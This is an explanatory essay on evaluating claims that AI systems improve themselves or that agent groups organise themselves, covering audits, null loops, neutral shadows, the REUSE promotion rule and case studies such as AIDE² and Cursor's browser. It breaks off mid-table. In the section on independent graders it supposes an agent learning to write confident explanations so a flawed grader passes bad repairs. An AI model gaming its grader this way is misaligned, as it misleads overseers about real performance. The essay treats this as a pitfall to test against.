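# How to test claims that AI systems improve themselves or that AI agents organise themselves

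## What the claims say and what a test must rule out

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve itself, and that the improved version would then be better at making the next improvement. I. J. Good described machines designing ever more capable successors in 1966, and researchers have been building pieces of the idea since the 1980s. A separate idea is that several AI programs, left to work together, might arrive at an orderly way of working that nobody gave them. Researchers now report experimental results on both. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that a search of a large preprint server in October 2026 found 173 papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, 153 of them posted that year.

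In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported that some leading companies apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into the improvement of a model, and others only to AI doing that work with full autonomy. The first kind is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in the article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The companies had not yet achieved the second kind. Anthropic said that its Claude model led 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision, and Elon Musk said that the process behind xAI's Grok models was not fully automated. Neither definition specifies what improved or compared with what, and a tester has to know both.

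### A minimal improvement loop

An agent is a program in which a language model, or some other learned policy, chooses actions, often with tools and a memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model, which is the large trained network, and a scaffold around it, which engineers often call a harness, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement can change either part. Retraining the model is slower but gives a more stable result, while edits to the harness are quick and easy to undo.

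An improvement loop is a repeated cycle with four parts: a current system, an improver that proposes a change to it, a development signal that scores the changed version, and a promotion rule that determines whether the changed version becomes the current system for the next round.

In a hypothetical example, a company has an agent that fixes software bugs. Every night a second language model, the improver, reads the transcripts of failed repairs and proposes one edit to the agent's harness. The improver has its own standing prompt. The edited agent then tries to fix 50 development bugs. If it fixes more of them than the current agent did, it replaces that agent. The company repeats this process for 20 nights.

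The development signal can come from software tests, a reference answer, another model's opinion or a person. The person's role is easy to overlook. Ren and colleagues recount that the practical success of EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The program can look like a very early case of self-improvement because it stored its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could rewrite and test.

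A rising development signal is poor proof of improvement, because every promoted change was selected for raising it. Proof has to come from an audit, a measurement that played no part in the loop's choices. Chen and colleagues ask for two kinds of independence. The audit must use held-out tasks, which nobody used to select changes, checkpoints or settings, and its grader must not share the systematic errors of the grader inside the loop. They cite a robotics loop in which a change had to pass replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task before promotion. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

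Suppose the audit for the bug-fixing agent consists of 200 bugs in a locked folder, with tests that neither the agent nor the improver has seen. The original agent fixes 80 of the bugs, or 40%.

### Five claims that come apart

Chen and colleagues distinguish five things people mean when they report self-improvement. The first is about the product, and the other four are about the process that made it.

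A product gain means that the final system beats the initial one on the audit when both have the same resources for each attempt. If the agent from night 20 fixes 104 of the 200 bugs, or 52%, the company has so far shown only a product gain of 12 percentage points.

Accumulation means that audited scores rise across the rounds. Suppose the company also audits the agents from nights 5, 10 and 15, and gets 53%, 54% and 52%. The whole gain came in the first five nights, so the accumulation claim is false even though the product claim is true. Real loops also stop improving early, and some get worse. A system named DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

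Repeatability means that the loop produces gains when someone runs it again from the same start. The company's first run might instead climb steadily from 40% through 43%, 46% and 49% to 52%. If the company then repeats the 20 nights four times and the final agents score 39%, 41%, 40% and 41%, the first run was lucky. It had both a product gain and accumulation, and the company can go on using that agent, but it shouldn't expect the loop to do the same for its next product. A loop can also be repeatable without accumulation, for example if every rerun jumps to 52% on the first night and stays there.

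The loop could also rewrite the improver's prompt, which has been fixed so far, along with the agent's harness. An improver gain means that the later improver produces better successors than the earlier one, from the same starting system and with the same budget. The agent's final score can't show this, because the agent and the improver changed together. Measuring an improver gain requires a swap test, in which both improvers start from the same agent. If each brings the original agent to 52%, there is no improver gain, however good the final agent is. The improver can also get better without the agent's score rising. For example, it might improve only on night 20, too late to help, so the agent is still at 40%.

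Compounding means that each improver gain is larger than the last. Suppose every improver starts from the original agent, and the first adds 6 points, the one from night 10 adds 9 and the one from night 20 adds 10. The improver got better twice, but by 3 points the first time and only 1 the second. Compounding would look more like 6, 9 and 14, where the gains are 3 and 5. A claim of compounding therefore depends on the claim of an improver gain. Apart from that dependence, the claims are, in the paper's words, "distinct rather than nested", and evidence for one does not count towards the next.

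The first three claims can all be true of a loop whose improver never changes, while the runaway process that worries people depends on the last two. A loop with a fixed improver is a search for better versions of something and is not recursive in any interesting sense. It may still be worth the money, since a company that wants fewer open bugs has no reason to care whether the improver is improving. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. The strongest claim was a better product in 36 of them, accumulation in 28 and a better improver in 26. Some developers are careful about the difference. The Frontis-MA1 team, for example, states that its system does not yet realise recursive self-improvement, so it needs evidence only for a better product.

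### A minimal group of agents

A group of agents also has few necessary parts. Each agent has a prompt, which holds its instructions, and usually a memory of past events. The agents exchange messages, and a scheduler, which is an ordinary program, sets when each one runs. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a recurring "heartbeat" serves as the scheduler. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses its regular rhythm to tell scheduled posts from posts that a person prompted.

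People choose every one of these parts, even in studies of spontaneous order. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) tested groups of 8 to 512 agents on interdependent tasks. All the agents had the same language model, prompt and tools, and a program enforced who could message whom, in a chain, a star, a tree or several other layouts. The researchers prescribed no other coordination and recorded what the agents did. This is a reasonable way to study spontaneous order, but any pattern that appears in a star-shaped network is partly a result of the layout the researchers chose.

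The company from the earlier example now runs six bug-fixing agents side by side. After a week, an engineer notices that no two agents ever work on the same bug. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The order may be scripted, with a dispatcher handing out the bugs or prompts specifying which ones each agent takes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats this as a normal part of building such systems, in which somebody allocates responsibilities and specifies the ordering, communication and synchronisation.

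The agents may announce their work because of knowledge they share through training. Their language model was trained on many discussions among programmers, who tend to say what they are working on before they start. Each agent does the same from its first minute, and would do so without any contact with the others.

It may come from human steering. Someone reads the messages and tells an agent to leave a bug alone.

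Or the agents may have learned it from one another. In the first days they collided, the collisions set them back, and each agent changed its behaviour in response until the collisions stopped. Only this last case is learned coordination. The other three can be just as useful, and an end-of-week log of which agent took which bug would look the same in all four cases.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, imagine an observer who sees six objects moving evenly around a circle. The objects could be bolted to one rotating frame, or outside forces could be moving them without any interaction between them. Each could be a simple robot that turns one way when its sensor detects another robot ahead and the other way when it doesn't. Or each could be running a controller that an engineer designed to make circles. The positions over time would be the same in all four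 cases. Vega and Nowzari conclude that no amount of such data shows whether the six are a swarm, so the observer also needs to know something about what is going on inside them.

In the third of their cases, the robots form a circle by reacting to each other, and nobody steers the group from outside. This is self-organisation by Vega and Nowzari's definition, which is that individuals produce a global pattern just by interacting. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2021) uses the term in much the same way. But the robots follow a fixed rule with no memory, so they organise themselves without learning anything. A study that shows interaction is necessary for a pattern has therefore ruled out a central controller, but it has not yet shown learned coordination, which requires the agents' behaviour to change with experience.

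In practice the sources mix. The headline result of *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 task runs, concerns agents that invented their own roles. But the best arrangement, in which the designers fixed the order of turns and left the roles open, beat fully autonomous coordination by 44%. That finding is useful for running a team of agents, though a good part of the result is due to the designers' script. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that models have social knowledge but need an explicit structure of roles and protocols to activate it.

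Training is the hardest source to exclude when the agents are language models. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), the human language these agents have learned dominates their behaviour, so any structure they display may come from the training text. The paper instead studies agents that signal through a designed channel of discrete symbols, where any structure that appears can be attributed to the demands of the task. However, these agents are much less like the ones companies use.

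### What "emergent" adds

Reports on groups of agents often describe the groups' order as emergent. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that researchers were using the word too freely, and proposed a test with three conditions. The first, design, is that someone built the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language. The second, observation, is that an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's global behaviour in a second language. The third, surprise, is that the two languages differ and the causal link between the local rules and the global behaviour is not obvious to the observer.

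One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated creature that follows just two rules on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right, and when it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. After tens of thousands of moves, the ant is building a "highway", a repeating strip that runs off in one direction forever. The ant passes the test. A robot that follows walls by combining a routine that seeks walls with one that avoids obstacles fails, because anyone who knows the two routines can work out the result.

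The problem with defining emergence by surprise is that surprise depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues concede this when they discuss simulated birds, whose flocking counted as a clear case of emergence in 1987 but perhaps no longer did once the technique had become routine in computer graphics. Standish (2001), in *On Complexity and Emergence*, argues that a property stops being surprising as soon as the observer has recognised it. Standish prefers to call a phenomenon emergent when the language of observation has a basic concept for it and the language of design has none, whether or not anyone is still surprised. *The Machine as Data* (2015) also objects to basing the definition on a subjective judgement.

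Ronald and colleagues partly answer this. They did not mean initial surprise to be enough, and asked how hard it is for the observer to close the gap between the two descriptions. Ronald and Sipper (2001) later argued in *Surprise versus unsurprise* that the gap stays open with evolved robots, because the engineer cannot fully explain the behaviour even when the robot works as intended. Surprise that lasts therefore differs from surprise that fades on reflection, but it is still a fact about what people understand.

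For language-model agents, the second condition causes more difficulty than the third. The observer must know the design fully, but the design includes whatever the model learned in training, which nobody can list. An observer who sees six agents divide up the bugs may be surprised only because they don't know how many programmers' conversations the model was trained on. "Emergent" is therefore a fair description of how a result struck the people who found it, but it doesn't rule out any of the four sources of order. Ronald and colleagues' suggestion that researchers write down what they expect before they start the run is still worth keeping.

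### Controls

Researchers need controls to tell the explanations apart. A control is a comparison designed to rule out one rival explanation. The researcher repeats the procedure with the suspected cause removed, or held equal on both sides, and checks whether the result still appears.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies how social norms form among language-model agents that play a repeated game, each deciding how much to pay into a shared fund. In the standard version, the prompt gives each agent its tendency to cooperate as a number, so the prompt itself might produce the norm. To test this, the study compares that version with one whose prompt describes the tendency without a number and another that omits the guidance about the agent's internal state altogether. A norm that appears under all three prompts does not depend on the number. It might still come from training, which changing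 the prompt can do little to rule out.

Each control generally addresses a single question, and the controls a study needs depend on its claims. Chen and colleagues note that a protected final test can establish a product gain on its own, whereas if a loop scored hundreds of candidates, the study also needs an estimate of what luck alone would have produced. Anyone who credits the gain to the loop itself has to show that spending the same money on a simpler method would have produced a smaller gain.

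| Rival explanation | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Luck in picking the best of many noisy scores | Null control: the same loop with shuffled feedback or proposals that cannot help |
| One lucky run | Several complete runs from the same start, each with an audit |
| More computing or more attempts | Equal-budget baseline: a simpler method with the same resources |
| A faulty grader | Audit on held-out tasks by a grader with unrelated errors |
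| A better agent with an unchanged improver | Swap test |
| Human repairs to the loop | A log of every intervention, and a run without them |
| A script behind the group's order | Ablation: the same group without the roles, turn order or controlling program |
| Conventions known from training | Agents that have never interacted, on tasks with unfamiliar conventions |
| Agreement by chance | Null control: the same measurement with partners or messages shuffled |
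| Human steering of the group | Comparison of scheduled activity with activity off the schedule |

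## Why uptime and activity counts are weak evidence

Announcements about self-improving systems and teams of agents usually include large numbers: the system ran for a week, or the agents sent thousands of messages, ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a million lines of code or accepted dozens of changes to themselves. A quick way to judge such a number is to ask what it would have been if nothing had improved.

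Most uptime and activity counts would be about the same whether or not the system was improving or organising itself. An improvement loop keeps running as long as someone pays for it, even if its proposals are worthless. If a scheduler wakes 1,000 agents every half hour and each posts one message, the platform gets 48,000 messages a day whatever the messages contain. The number of experiments is roughly the budget divided by the cost of one experiment, and the number of lines of code depends mostly on how much text the operator pays the model to write.

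A count of accepted changes can also mislead, even though each change had to beat the current version in a test. A loop promotes some changes even when every proposal is worthless, and it's possible to work out roughly how many to expect. So if the company with the bug-fixing agent reports that its loop rejected 17 of 20 proposals and promoted three, those figures alone don't show that the three were improvements.

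### What a loop accepts when nothing improves

Chen and colleagues derive the number for what they call a null loop. The loop scores a starting system and then N proposals, one after another, on the same development tasks. It promotes a proposal whenever the proposal scores higher than the current system. No proposal is any better or worse than the starting system, so every version has the same true quality u, and the score of version i is

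r(i) = u + e(i)

where e(i) is luck. The derivation assumes that each version's luck is independent of the others' and comes from the same continuous distribution, with standard deviation σ.

Since u is the same for everyone, luck alone determines the promotions. At any point the current system is the version with the highest score so far. Proposal number i therefore wins promotion only if its score is the highest of i + 1 scores, which are those of the starting system and the first i proposals. All of these versions are equally good, so each is equally likely to be the luckiest, and the chance is 1/(i + 1). That is one half for the first proposal, a third for the second and one in a hundred for the 99th. Adding up the chances gives

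expected promotions = 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(N + 1)

which is 4.2 for N = 99. The size of the noise does not appear in this formula. A precise test and a sloppy one produce the same number of false promotions, as long as ties are rare.

Noisier scores make the false gain larger. The final system's score is the highest of N + 1 scores, while the starting system's score was not selected for being high. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the two scores is σ × m, where m is the expected maximum of N + 1 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 100 draws, m is 2.51.

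Suppose there are 100 development tasks and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. The number of passes then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 5 percentage points. With 99 worthless proposals, the expected false gain is 5 × 2.51, or about 12.5 points. A chart of the run would typically climb from 50% to over 62% in about four steps.

| Worthless proposals | Expected promotions | Expected false gain with 5 points of noise |
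|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 7.9 points |
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.2 points |

N is the number of candidates scored, not the number of rounds, so a loop that tries 50 candidates a night for 20 nights has an N of 1,000 and belongs in the bottom row. The chart would also look believable, because about half of the promotions in a run of 99 proposals come in the first ten. The score rises quickly and then flattens, much as it would in a real system with diminishing returns.

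The bug-fixing company had 50 development bugs, a 40% starting rate and 20 nights. The noise in its development score is about 6.9 points, and the expected false gain is about 13 points. A rise from 40% to 53% would not yet be a reason to think the agent had improved.

### When the assumptions fail

Chen and colleagues offer the null loop as a reference point, not as a bound on what real loops do. Real proposals often break something, and harmful proposals seldom win, so a loop whose proposals are mostly harmful will promote fewer than the formula predicts. A loop that requires a lead of several points before promoting a proposal will also promote fewer.

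Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because every version faces the same development tasks. If those tasks happen to suit this kind of agent, all their scores rise by the same amount, which cancels out when the loop compares them. Let ρ be the share of the noise variance common to all versions. The ranking depends only on the rest, so the expected number of promotions stays at 4.2, but the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it falls by half, to about 6.3 points. With ρ = 1 all scores are identical and the loop promotes nothing.

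The 5-point figure is also somewhat high because it is based on an even chance of passing every task. An agent that always passes 40 tasks, always fails another 40 and has an even chance on the remaining 20 also averages 50%, but its noise is only 2.2 points. The false gain from 99 worthless proposals is then about 5.6 points.

Lucky gains can also carry over from one version to the next, which raises the count. If an edit happens to suit a few of the development tasks but is useless elsewhere, every later version built on it keeps the extra points. In the extreme case, each proposal starts from its parent's score and is equally likely to go up or down. The loop then promotes about 50 of its 99 proposals without any general improvement. So a count far above 4.2 doesn't prove improvement, and a low count doesn't rule it out, since the first proposal could be a breakthrough that nothing later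 beats.

### The acceptance counts of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Over the eight days of the main run, the loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The paper calls this evidence of a sustained trend. Two further runs of the same protocol accepted two and four proposals.

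If all three runs had 99 proposals each, the null loop would accept 12.6 in total on average, and the actual total was 13. The seven acceptances in the main run are not remarkable either. The null count for 99 proposals has a standard deviation of about 1.9 and is seven or more about one time in nine.

Some proposals were too buggy to run and got no grade. They could not be promoted, so N should count only the proposals that ran. This correction is fairly small because the expected count grows slowly with N. If half of the 99 proposals had crashed, the expected count would fall from 4.2 to 3.5.

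The timing of the acceptances, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, is a better clue than their total. Acceptances become rarer over time in a null loop, which would have about 1.3 from step 28 onwards, whereas AIDE² had five. Independent luck would rarely produce that many, but inherited luck could. This run also had the most acceptances of the three, and it is easy to find a suggestive pattern after seeing the data.

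The grade that the loop used to choose between agents rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Selection among 100 equally good agents would produce that rise only if the noise in a single grade were about 0.03. Regrading the unchanged starting agent ten times would give a fair idea of whether the noise is that large. Srikanth and colleagues warn that noise from the agents' own searches compounds with noise from the grading, and that one falsely accepted rewrite becomes the basis for everything after it.

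AIDE² may well have improved its agent, but only an audit can show that. On the held-out ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, the average score rose from 1,536 for the starting agent to 1,790 for the final one, with standard errors of 33 and 9. A null loop would produce no gain on average. This evidence would be equally strong whether the loop had accepted one change or thirty.

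### Neutral shadows

Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in simulated populations, faced the same problem in the 1990s. Species in a simulated ecosystem constantly appear, spread and die out. But a species can spread by luck even when none is fitter than any other, so a simulation with a lot of activity may contain no adaptation.

*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* defines the activity of a species as its population count, and evolutionary activity as what remains after subtracting the neutral part, which is due to luck. To measure the neutral part, the researcher runs a second copy of the simulation, called a neutral shadow, that replaces selection with random choice but is otherwise identical. If a typical species builds up 500 units of activity in the original and 450 in the shadow, only 50 units are a sign of adaptation.

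*Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used three statistics (diversity, new activity and average cumulative activity) to sort systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or growing without limit. It applied them to the fossil record, to John Holland's simulated ecosystem Echo, and to Echo's "shadow", a version of the simulation in which selection is random. Adaptive activity showed unbounded growth in the fossil record but not in Echo.

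A neutral shadow keeps the improver's proposals but selects among them at random, whereas a null loop keeps the selection process but makes the proposals worthless. The bug-fixing company could run a neutral shadow by letting the same improver propose edits and tossing a coin to decide which ones to promote. If the agent's harness grows just as long and elaborate under coin tosses, its growth is not evidence of learning.

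The method has two weaknesses. Each system needs its own shadow, which makes systems hard to compare, and subtracting the effect of luck doesn't make a measure useful. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes a series of toy models, the last of which showed unbounded evolutionary activity as Bedau and colleagues had defined it. The models were so underwhelming that Maley concluded there must be more to open-ended evolution than that. Any activity count for AI agents could also give a high result for an unimpressive system, even with a proper control.

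### A robot with many upgrades and no success

The robotics loop from the previous section is probably the clearest case of activity without progress. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes language-model agents that wrote and tested skills for a simulated kitchen robot. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The loop ran for several weeks and accepted about 55 changes to the robot's skills, but it never completed the task in 123 rounds.

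That is far more acceptances than the six or seven a null loop gets from 1,000 proposals. The promotion rules differ, so the comparison is rough, but chance in a single fair contest is an unlikely explanation. Some of the changes were real local improvements. Others were overfitted, and the loop accepted about two dozen based on replays of the same situations the improver had seen.

The real improvements failed to add up because the task was a chain of about fifteen steps. Wang gives a formula for what an improvement to one step is worth:

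gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at the step × chance of finishing afterwards

Suppose a new skill raises the chance of a successful grasp from 30% to 60%. If 5% of attempts reach the grasp, and 10% of successful grasps lead to a completed task, task success rises by 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.15 percentage points. In practice, more than half of the fridge attempts failed at the first step, and almost none got past the fourth. In round 118, a new grasping skill beat the old one on unseen scenes, including one from a held-out task, but the next five rounds produced no task successes.

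The first step was to find the top shelf. The robot's vision models could detect shelves but not identify which one was on top, so the agents wrote geometric rules to try to do this. The rules grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds, and they kept changing. Measured by code or commits, this was the most productive part of the project. A different kind of vision model correctly identified the top shelf in all four recorded images Wang tried it on. The agents later registered models of this kind, but the robot's code never called them.

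Even the count of successes was misleading. The robot sometimes succeeded at an easier task, putting an object in the sink, but mostly because it dropped the object and it happened to fall in.

The project did produce one capability from start to finish. The agents worked out that the condiments were out of view, asked for a model that could choose where to look, debugged it and turned it into a search skill. That kind of failure then disappeared. This is a single uncontrolled experiment, and Wang presents it as such.

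### Hundreds of experiments, two rejections

Research agents can also produce high activity counts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' work. They call this a shadow evaluation, a term unrelated to neutral shadows. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful processors.

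The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and typeset two full papers. The reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents did a lot of work and achieved little, and the logs show why. They began with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats without changing direction. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both runs used less than half of their budget for model usage.

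Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. These are reasonable worries, although a repeat of one experiment with a different model and harness failed in much the same ways. The result is also a snapshot from mid-2026. In October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reported on five papers by agents that had chosen their own questions. One AI reviewer judged all five good enough for a workshop. A stricter one agreed in three of its ten reviews and called the other seven borderline. Neither clearly recommended any of the papers for a main conference. That may be progress, but AI reviewers are a weaker test than expert authors. One of the AI reviewing tools in the shadow evaluations had recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected.

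### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 the coding startup Cursor used a swarm of agents to write a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of its experiments, in which hundreds of agents worked at once on a single project and wrote over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that chief executive Michael Truell said the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention, in a post that drew more than six million views.

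emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) criticised Cursor's write-up for providing no working version of the code, no build instructions and no reproducible demonstration. By the post's standard, a program that compiles and loads a simple page would have been enough.

A few days later Willison did get it running. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of Willison's note, describes a Google homepage that looked mostly right, but with unstyled buttons, a huge stray plus icon and a garbled tab name. The two accounts may concern different versions of the code, so both could be accurate. Opening one page was still better evidence of whether the code worked than the line count was.

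Code size is weak evidence of how hard a result was to get. Later that month Willison (2026) reported that one engineer with one agent had produced a solid basic page renderer in three days, in 20,000 lines. The two projects differed in scope, but Cursor's browser clearly wasn't fifty times better for having fifty times as much code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the engineer behind that browser explained that Cursor had built it to observe how the agents behaved and never meant it to be usable software. A week of activity is a good result for that purpose, but it is misleading when readers take it as evidence about the product.

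### More code, fewer extra releases

Researchers have studied the same question more carefully for counts of human programmers' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and it roughly doubled. A public target like this gives people a reason to game it, so the study checked the data for signs that they had.

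Each developer's pull request count began to rise when that person started using AI, and it took about nine months to double. If developers were only responding to pressure, everybody's count should have risen soon after the order. The number of files per pull request stayed the same, and lines of code per developer grew by a factor of about 2.2 while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. If developers were cutting the same work into smaller pieces, each pull request should have shrunk.

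These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was worth having. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than any other kind, and it is unclear from the study whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Because the gains shrank at each step closer to users, an evaluator who can measure only one of these would do best to measure downloads, or releases rather than lines of code if download counts are unavailable.

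### What uptime does show

Running unattended for a week is still an achievement, because an agent has to recover from errors, keep track of what it has done and avoid getting stuck. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the shadow evaluations, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to hit a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents got past every obstacle but one, a bug in the harness that a person had to patch.

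Sometimes longer running time is itself a gain in reliability, and AIDE² gives an example with a known cause. The starting agent copied its whole history into its prompts, and 53 of its test runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the model to read. The later agents used short summaries, and none of their runs ended early for that reason.

Anyone who claims reliability should report it as a rate, with the number of runs started, the number that finished without help and the time between interventions. A single long run that a company chose to publicise provides none of these figures. A system can also run reliably without making progress. Wang's simulator was deterministic and reused the same four starting conditions for each task, so the robot repeated exactly the same failed attempts at the fridge for more than a dozen rounds in a row while the loop ran without interruption.

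## Held-out tasks and independent graders

The bug-fixing company's 200 locked bugs protect its audit against lucky selection, but the grader can still be wrong. Suppose the same language model judges repairs in both the nightly loop and the audit, and tends to accept bad repairs that come with confident explanations. An agent that learns to write confident explanations will score better on the locked bugs without fixing any more of them. The audit therefore needs an independent grader as well as held-out tasks.

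Many studies do not test on held-out tasks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies, of which 54 tested the final system on tasks not used for any selection. In a smaller random sample that human readers checked, the share was only 45%. The most common fault was also using the test tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report.

### Three causes of false promotion

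In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues distinguish three causes of false promotion: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting to earlier results on the same tasks.

Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates favours the lucky one, as in the null loop. If the company's improver proposed eight equally good edits in a night, the winner's score would be nearly 10 points too high on average.

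The more edits a system tests, the more likely it is to approve a worthless one by chance. Suppose a test wrongly approves a worthless edit 5% of the time. If the system tests one worthless edit each night for 20 nights, and the results are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Both problems would remain even if the company used fresh bugs every night. The usual solution is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. A Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

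Adaptation is a problem only when the loop reuses its tasks. The improver bases its next edits on what worked on these particular 50 bugs, so the edits are partly a product of the bugs that will test them. Sun and colleagues construct an extreme case. Roughly, an improver proposes changes that have no real effect but happen to help on some tasks and hurt on others, then combines the ones that did well on the evaluation tasks into a single change. If it combines 16 changes that each lead by one standard error, the total lead is 16 times as large but the noise is only 4 times as large, so the combination leads by four standard errors even though its true gain is zero. A Bonferroni correction doesn't cover this, because it assumes that nobody used the test tasks to construct the candidate.

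### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues designed the promotion rule REUSE to deal with all three causes at once. The user chooses an error level α, say 5%. There is then at least a 95% probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement, even though the loop tests every candidate on the same tasks.

The company first sets aside a fixed evaluation set that nobody has used in development. The improver can freely use other development data. It is told which candidate, if any, was promoted based on the evaluation set, but not the scores or which tasks failed.

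In each round, REUSE compares every candidate with the current system, task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail carry no information about which is better, so it drops them. On the remaining M tasks one system passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better than the current system, its chance of winning any of these tasks is at most one half. The paired sign test therefore asks how often a fair coin would do as well:

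chance = probability of at least W heads in M tosses

where W is the number of tasks the candidate wins. With 22 wins and 8 losses the chance is 0.8%, which would pass an ordinary 5% test easily.

REUSE demands much more than that. The error budget for each comparison is

δ = α × w_t × v_p / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

Here, t is the current round, p is the number of promotions so far, K is the number of candidates per round, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the earlier rounds. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) spread the risk over the run so that the total risk never exceeds α.

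Take round 10 after two promotions, with eight candidates per round and α = 0.05. The weights are 1/110 and 1/12. There are 36 ways to place two promotions among the nine earlier rounds and 8 × 8 = 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 2,304 possible histories. Each history leads to eight candidates in round 10, so the loop could be making any of 18,432 comparisons. The budget for each is

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 18,432) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

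This counting accounts for adaptation because the improver learns only the decisions. For any given history of decisions, the next candidates are the same whatever tasks the evaluation set contains. They could therefore have been chosen in advance, so the sign test is valid. REUSE then corrects for every possible history, including the 2,303 that didn't happen. If the improver saw exact scores, REUSE would have to correct for far more histories.

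By default, half of each budget goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. In the example, the chance calculated in the sign test therefore has to be below about 1 × 10⁻⁹. If the two versions get different results on 30 tasks, the new version passes only if it wins all 30. For example, if the company ran REUSE on a fresh set of 50 bugs and the current agent fixed 20 of them, a new version would have to fix all 50.

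A larger evaluation set makes the rule usable. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gain it can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain ≈ √(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which the two systems differ. If they differ on 10% of tasks, the budget above allows REUSE to detect gains of about 4.5 percentage points with 2,000 tasks and 2 points with 10,000.

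Using the evaluation set less often also helps. If the improver picks a single candidate on development data before each test, K is 1. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues count only the rounds that use the evaluation set. The fourth such test after two promotions has a budget of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is far easier to meet.

Sun and colleagues prove that this severity is needed for one class of threshold rules. The bar has to rise at a comparable rate, or an improver that sees only promotion decisions can eventually gain a false promotion.

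REUSE makes the loop's own decisions more trustworthy, but its evaluation set is still part of the development signal. Sun and colleagues therefore used separate data to check whether the promotions reflected real improvements.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiment on Covertype, a dataset about forests, where the task was to tell one type of tree cover from six others. In each of 200 rounds, a language model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine-learning classifier. The researchers ran each promotion rule with 30 random seeds and two sizes of evaluation set. They checked every promotion on 50,000 held-out examples and counted it as false if it brought no gain on those examples.

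| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain wins | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Largest gain wins, editing one of the four best versions so far ("Elite") | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
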